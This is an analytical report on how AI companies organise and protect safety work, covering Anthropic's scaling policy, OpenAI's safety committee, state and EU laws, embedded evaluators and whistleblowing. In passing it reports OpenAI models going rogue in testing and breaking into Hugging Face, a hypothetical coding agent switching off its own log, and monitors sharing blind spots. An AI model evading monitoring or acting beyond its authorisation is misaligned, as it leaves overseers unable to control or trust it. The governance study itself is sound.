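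The committee also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The engineers had early access, detailed knowledge and a formal duty to a regulator, but Boeing controlled their careers. Most safety staff at AI companies have less than these engineers had. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say over each appointment and banned interference with the engineers' work.

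### Where the comparison with AI fails

Complete separation from the people who build the models is more damaging for AI safety staff than it would be for aircraft inspectors, who can check a design against detailed rules drawn from a century of flying. Alignment has no such rules, so safety staff often have to invent a test before they can run it. To do that, they need chips, unfinished models and conversations with the builders.

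The risks also differ in timing. A shuttle on the ground endangers few people, so a final check before launch can prevent most of the harm. An AI model can cause harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed. A safety team that first sees a model just before its public release would be too late to prevent such harm.

AI companies also change their products much faster than NASA did. NASA flew a few shuttle missions a year with vehicles it had known for decades, whereas an AI company may change a model every few weeks. An independent authority that had to approve each change would either become very large or start approving changes without much thought.

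Boeing's engineers also differed from an AI company's safety staff in that they represented a regulator with the legal power to ground aircraft. This makes their silence more worrying, because if they felt pressure from their managers, researchers who represent only their employer probably will too. However, a well-known AI researcher can usually find another job within weeks, which makes it easier to speak up.

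Both cases are famous because people died, so they can show how an arrangement fails but not how often. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades before the 737 MAX, and most of the aircraft they helped to certify have flown safely.

### Robinson and the nuclear plants

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 about why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, describes Robinson as a conduit between the people who build the models and the interested public. Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and he says he joined in 2023 sceptical of both the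 grandest hopes for AI and the worst fears.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which means releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and repairing it. This approach makes some failures inevitable, and he argued that the stakes rise as models become more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He also asked readers to imagine AI agents behaving like gangs of extortionists who never sleep and lock hospitals out of their computers.

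Even a small risk per launch makes a serious failure nearly inevitable over enough launches. Suppose each launch has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. The chance of 12 launches without one is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 46 per cent. Over 50 launches it is 92 per cent. A company can tolerate these odds if a serious failure means a week of bad publicity, but not if it means hospitals shut down.

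Robinson wanted AI companies to copy industries such as nuclear power. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him calling for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote. He blamed the sprint from one launch to the next, not his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, according to *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

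OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, Astra, which had failed its own safety tests. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's checks could stop a launch, but it is a weaker answer to Robinson's example, because the rogue behaviour he cited happened during testing, before any launch.

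Marshall found Robinson's proposal for regulation reasonable but wondered whether Robinson had absorbed OpenAI's assumptions during his three years there, particularly about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". This doubt does not much weaken the proposal because, as Marshall points out, the case for regulation is much the same whether the danger comes from the technology or from sloppy teams.

A more serious weakness of the nuclear comparison is that redundancy works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If two completely independent safeguards each miss a dangerous action 1 time in 100, both will miss it 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, both will miss it about 1 time in 900. Nuclear engineers understand their equipment well enough to look for shared causes. AI companies often use one AI model to monitor another, and the two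 may miss the same things because they learned from similar data. Robinson seems to recognise part of the problem, since he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI.

Two groups of testers who use the same tests and answer to the same executive provide much less than two layers of protection, because one decision by that executive can weaken both. A company that wants real redundancy needs some safety staff inside the model teams and others who don't depend on the head of research.

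### Combining the two

Safety staff can work in the model teams and also report to a head of safety outside research. Whether this works depends on what each manager controls. If the project manager sets a researcher's pay and the head of safety only receives a monthly report, the researcher in practice answers only to the project manager. The arrangement is much stronger if the project manager directs the daily work while the head of safety decides pay, promotion and when the posting ends.

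NASA moved towards a design like this after the Columbia accident. Its projects now have "technical authorities", engineers and safety specialists who work alongside the project managers. Their authority and funding come from outside the project, and they can take disagreements with its manager up their own chain of command.

An AI company with 30 safety staff might place 18 of them in model teams and keep nine in a central group that tests every major model. The head of safety leads all 27, and two auditors report to the board. In week 8 of a project, an embedded researcher notices that a coding agent has switched off its own log. The project manager thinks this is a minor bug and wants to continue, but the researcher also tells the head of safety, who asks the central group to prepare a test for it. The builders fix the fault, and in week 18 the central group runs its test, which the builders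 haven't seen and so can't have trained the model to pass. Months later, the auditors pick a few launches at random and check whether the promised tests took place and whether anyone softened the results.

Splitting safety staff between a central group and the model teams costs more than keeping a single team. Two managers will sometimes give a researcher conflicting instructions, and builders may stop talking openly to a colleague who reports elsewhere. The central group may also lose touch with how the models work. Rotating specialists through a model team for a year or so would help, because they would return with fresh knowledge and new contacts, but the model team would lose them just as they became useful. A company with two or three safety staff, as xAI had for most of 2025, cannot fill all these posts and would have to hire outsiders for some of the checking.

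A second reporting line also gives little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety for saying no. Professional standards for internal audit address this problem by giving the board a say in appointing and removing the chief auditor. An AI company could apply the same rule to its head of safety.

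## Which rules and structures have kept safety work in place?

Giving the board a say over the head of safety is one way to protect safety work from a chief executive's change of mind. AI companies have tried others since 2023, including published policies, a trust that elects directors, board committees and outside evaluators. Governments have also added legal duties. A chief executive would find it hardest to undo the laws and the promises that OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in 2025, but there is little public evidence that either has ever stopped a launch. Anthropic showed clearer restraint in late 2026, when it voluntarily decided to delay training its next model.

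### Anthropic's policy and the officer who oversees it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, was the first major safety framework. It consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

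The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the versions in force in 2025, this officer approved decisions to train or release the most capable models, checked that the policy had enough resources, received reports of breaches and told the board about serious ones. Formally, that is more authority than any head of safety at OpenAI seems to have had. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also Anthropic's chief science officer. He therefore helps to take the risks that he judges, and the three lines of defence model separates those roles.

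Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed how the company launched at least one model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the policy's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not bind Anthropic tightly, because the company can change a requirement shortly before it applies. The board can amend the policy on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting a trust that elects some of the directors. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model from sophisticated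 insiders. There may have been good technical reasons for this change.

### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause. Time magazine described this as the end of the company's flagship safety pledge. It also reported that Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

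Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide. A RAND report had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

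The first reason is the weakest argument for dropping the promise, because Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguity by assuming that a model had crossed the threshold, and it could have continued to do so. The third is stronger. If no company can meet a standard, promising to stop until it is met means leaving the field to competitors, and Kaplan told Time that this would not help anyone. Critics can reply that the promise was only worth having for cases in which keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic says it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so nobody could see whether it would have kept the promise.

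Version 3.0 replaces the old promise by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports.

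Public goals can get safety work done. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks as well as the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with its bounties from April to September. But such a goal cannot delay a launch, and Anthropic may change it at any time.

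Anthropic has also been changing the policy more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of these revisions were presumably minor, but a safety researcher who wants to hold a manager to the policy first has to check which version applies.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the revision. In a public letter, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, not only AI, and described repeatedly seeing, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter predates the new policy and does not identify a decision that Sharma opposed, so it is poor evidence about the revision. It does show that someone close to the work doubted whether good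 intentions were enough.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be a stronger safeguard than intentions alone. The trustees own no stake in the company, but the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow until the trust could choose a majority of the board. The board can replace the chief executive, so the trustees have indirect power over the person who decides how the company is organised.

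Anthropic's executives cannot abolish the trust on their own. Under the terms the company published in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision deliberately in case the experiment failed, but it also lets investors remove a body that was meant to be independent of them. Anthropic was still a private company when it wrote those terms, and its shares began trading in November 2026.

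The trust is best known for appointing directors, such as the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. No public account describes it overruling management on safety. If a chief executive moved the evaluation team under the head of product, the trustees could object at once, but forcing a reversal would be slow because they would have to work through the directors or replace them.

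### A delay that Anthropic chose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies had to slow down. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing.

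The most striking step was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is separate from the pause in general releases that Eadicicco described, which affects when customers get a model and not when Anthropic builds it.

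Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thought the model behind this estimate slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic continued its other research, including much of the work that leads to better models.

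If Anthropic kept to it, the 14-day wait would postpone dangerous abilities more than the six-week training delay, though it looks like the smaller sacrifice. The training delay happens once, but the wait applies to each major new model. By Lifland's median estimates, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty and cover only when dangerous abilities arrive, not what Anthropic's staff achieve during the six weeks, which was the main reason for the training delay.

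The essay also described a reorganisation that favoured safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If these staff work on safety full time, this is one of the largest transfers towards safety that any AI company has announced. Amodei called the first moves indefinite, which means they have no end date but also no guaranteed length.

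Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders don't always punish caution. Critics were less satisfied. Earlier in November, more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters against using AI to build better AI, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

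The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It suggests that a company can hold back without a rule forcing it to, if its leaders want to. But the staff who asked for more time in November needed Amodei's agreement, and they will need it again in January.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the group can influence a launch but cannot prevent one, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

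In July 2025 OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards for biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. As with Claude Opus 4, the company's safety framework changed the conditions of the launch. The 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. Any protection the framework gave a safety team's work therefore depended partly on what competitors did.

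The Safety and Security Committee sits above the advisory group. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, less than two weeks after Superalignment ended, with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left that September, when Zico Kolter became chair and the board gave the committee the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Altman's departure was probably the most important change, because a committee can hardly act as a check on the chief executive if he is a member.

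It is not clear whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI cancelled the launch of Astra in October 2026 after the model failed its tests, which shows that someone at the company could stop a release, but not that the committee did so.

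### What the attorneys general required

The committee is harder to remove than it used to be. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, planned in 2025 to turn its business into a more conventional company, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to oppose the plan. They agreed that October, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the new company, OpenAI Group, through the power to appoint and remove its directors.

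Several of the conditions concern safety directly:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
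- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Altman could not cancel these conditions in a reorganisation, because OpenAI made the promises to officials who can take it to court. The committee also has the broadest release authority of any body in this section, because it can stop a launch without showing that a model has crossed a particular threshold.

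There are two reasons not to rely too much on OpenAI's safety committee. First, when OpenAI restructured, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors who have approved a launch plan for the company may find it awkward to oppose it for the foundation. Second, the conditions placed on the restructuring protect the committee but not the teams whose tests it needs. In July 2026, while those conditions were in force, OpenAI replaced its head of safety systems and left Preparedness without a head.

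In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep him out. A formal power is less effective if the people who hold it expect to lose their positions for using it.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now affect who is responsible for catastrophic risk inside an AI company: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table covers their main provisions for the largest developers.

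| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Responsibility for risk | Publish the internal governance practices that make the company follow its framework | Much the same as California, after amendment | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and auditing of risk to named roles |
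| Resources | No specific duty | No specific duty | Enough staff, money, information and compute |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

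SB 53 lets a company design its own framework but requires the company to follow it. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a safety process quietly. For instance, if OpenAI's published framework gives a task to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI cannot lawfully ignore the group unless it rewrites the framework. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

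An early dispute over SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, and admitted that the text was ambiguous. Before 2026 the accusation would have been of a broken promise rather than a possible offence.

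The European code is the only one of the three that covers how companies assign responsibility internally. A company that signs its safety chapter must assign someone in senior management to support and monitor its work on severe risks, and that person must not also be responsible for research or product development. The company must also give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

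If the code had applied in 2023, Superalignment's leaders could have called their shortage of chips a possible breach, though OpenAI could have answered that the code covers risks from models it was about to sell, not research on future ones. Neither Mia Glaese nor Mark Chen, who now oversee OpenAI's safety teams, could fill the independent post, because both are also responsible for research. OpenAI can still comply if another executive fills it, but the parts of Chen's memo that Wired quoted did not name one.

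The code is voluntary, but a company that leaves it is still subject to the AI Act and has to show some other way of managing severe risks. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only four months ago, and enforcement takes time.

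State laws face a different threat because Congress may override them. In the second essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed and wanted any exception to be very narrow. Many people in the industry would prefer a single national rule, so the state laws may be less permanent than they look.

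### Assessors inside the building

Laws and committees both need someone to find out what is happening inside a company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators with nearly the same access to staff and systems as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them by citing the attack on Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch. Many risks also depend on a company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and nobody can learn those from the model alone.

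On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. The six METR staff members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove some sensitive information.

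OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed subject for a limited time and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
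|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risks and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | On site, for the agreed review |

In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of organisations but noted that OpenAI linked the programme to a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. One term OpenAI agreed to does protect readers, by letting Apollo Research explain the conditions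 and limits of its work in public (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out its working conditions before the results are in.

The right to publish was seriously tested when METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

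A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on 4 December that Anthropic could not give them the full report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also summarised the report's findings that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at around twice its earlier rate and that, by METR's estimate, which had substantial uncertainty, AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

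Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a cautious company should not publish instructions for faster AI research. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. METR is allowed to say that evidence is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it, which reduces the problem but does not solve it.

METR has also shown that it will disagree with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An internal safety team could have reached the same view, but the public might never have heard about it.

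Critics doubt that any of this amounts to control. Amodei compared the assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and that METR has close social ties to people at AI companies, ties that METR discloses.

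Funding is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

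As critics say, assessors cannot stop a launch. But they can publicise a change the company made quietly, which most of the safety staff in earlier sections could not do. A company can also dismiss its assessors, but it would have to explain why, and they would be free to give their own account.

### How hard is each one to undo?

The ranking below runs from the safeguard that a chief executive would find hardest to undo to the easiest.

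| Rank | Safeguard | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State laws and the EU's AI Act | New legislation, or leaving a very large market |
| 2 | The attorneys general's conditions, including the powers of OpenAI's board committee | New terms with two states, or a fight in court |
| 3 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large majority of shareholders |
| 4 | The EU code of practice | Withdrawing, then satisfying the Commission in another way |
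| 5 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A board vote after consulting the trust |
| 6 | Embedded assessors | Ending an agreement, or letting it run out |
| 7 | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Overruling its advice or appointing new members |
| 8 | Anthropic's training delay, 14-day wait and staff transfers | A decision by management |

The top three depend on people whom the chief executive does not employ. The trust, in third place, could arguably rank above the attorneys general, because a trust that chose most of the board could dismiss a chief executive, which the attorneys general cannot do directly. It ranks lower because shareholders who want faster growth might agree to weaken it, while the attorneys general have no financial reason to give way. The policy ranks above the assessors because changing it takes a board vote, though Anthropic's record of revisions suggests this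 isn't a high barrier.

A safeguard can be permanent and still do little for a particular team. For example, the invented company in the first section kept its 30 testers but cut their chips from 200 to 50 and moved the team under a policy director. California law would allow both changes, as long as the company published any material change to its framework. The European code would allow the new manager, because a policy director does not run research, but might forbid the cut in chips. A board committee like OpenAI's could delay the next launch until the testers got their chips back. An embedded assessor would probably notice the cut first and could publish it, but could not reverse it. Without an assessor, the regulators and the committee might learn of the cut only if one of the testers told them.

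## What can safety staff do when they object?

A tester who loses chips or access in a reorganisation can tell a manager, use a hotline, go to the board, go to a regulator, resign in public, or disclose information without permission. These options are listed roughly in order of how much the employee stands to lose. American law now protects employees who use some of the quieter options, but it gives very little protection to those who go public.

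### From a word with the manager to a leak

Telling a manager is the easiest option. In 2026 two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. The two employees had therefore pointed to a real weakness that the company could fix. California law protects some staff who give such a warning, but it cannot make a manager act on it.

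Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone lost their job because they objected. Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and OpenAI dismissed her in early 2026. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

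A hotline lets staff report a problem without giving their names. OpenAI had one by June 2024, and California has required the largest developers to run an anonymous channel since January 2026. Staff in a small team may still be easy to identify, because a complaint about biological testing may have only five or six possible authors. Hotline reports are also confidential, so examples rarely become public. The closest public example is a formal internal report by Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer. In December 2023 he warned the company that its image generator, which Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had tested before launch, could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. When he posted an open letter, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission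 and spoke to CNBC. Within days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, which it had not done in the three months after his internal report.

Staff can bypass the chief executive and take an objection to the board. Directors can overrule a chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives the staff are complaining about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former Superalignment researcher, told Patel that he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign spies inadequate, and shared it with some directors after a security incident. By his account, the company gave him a formal warning for this and later cited the warning when it fired him. OpenAI has said that raising these concerns did not lead to his dismissal. It fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information,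 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

Safety staff can take their objections to a regulator, which has powers that a board may be reluctant to use. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees and outside experts sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. They argued that the plan would strip the two officials of their power to protect the public's interest in the nonprofit, according to Fortune. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and in October it accepted the attorneys general's safety conditions. The attorneys general were already examining the plan, so the letter may have made only a small difference. The former employees also took less risk than current staff would have, since OpenAI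 could no longer fire them.

Employees who resign publicly lose their jobs but can attract enormous attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies cared more about winning than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. People who resign publicly are still bound by confidentiality, so they mostly describe their worries in general terms. Jan Leike, for instance, wrote that his team had struggled for compute but gave no figures.

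The most dangerous option for staff is to take internal documents. Frances Haugen worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with threats to elections. Facebook dissolved the team in December 2020, and she later said that was when she stopped trusting the company to spend what safety required. She copied thousands of pages of internal research, then gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Wall Street Journal. US federal law protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, but gives much less protection to people who give the same documents to a newspaper.

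### How OpenAI tied silence to shares

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing money they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of its future profits. The units vested, or became the employee's property, as the employee worked. For some people, they were worth more than everything else they owned.

OpenAI's equity agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested units. The release also made them promise never to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause) and never to mention that the promise existed. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in the occasional sales of units to investors. Because the company was private, someone shut out of those sales might have no way to sell units worth millions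 on paper.

The arrangement was hard to discover because most people who knew about it had agreed not to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and said so publicly. He believed he was giving up units worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. On 17 May 2024, two days after Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox.

Sam Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company papers, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel units. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, the threat could still silence people. Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team stayed anonymous partly for fear of losing their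 shares.

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from the standard papers and released people from existing promises not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them. They still had to protect confidential information. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities, by requiring them to get the company's consent first and to give up any reward for reporting.

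### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI changed its exit terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Two others came from Google DeepMind. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* wrongly described all 13 as former OpenAI staff.

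The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Staff must have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
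- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- If other channels have failed, companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks.

The fourth was the hardest for companies to accept because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed. The employee might be wrong, or might release something useful to a competitor or criminal. To limit these risks, the signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and valued debate.

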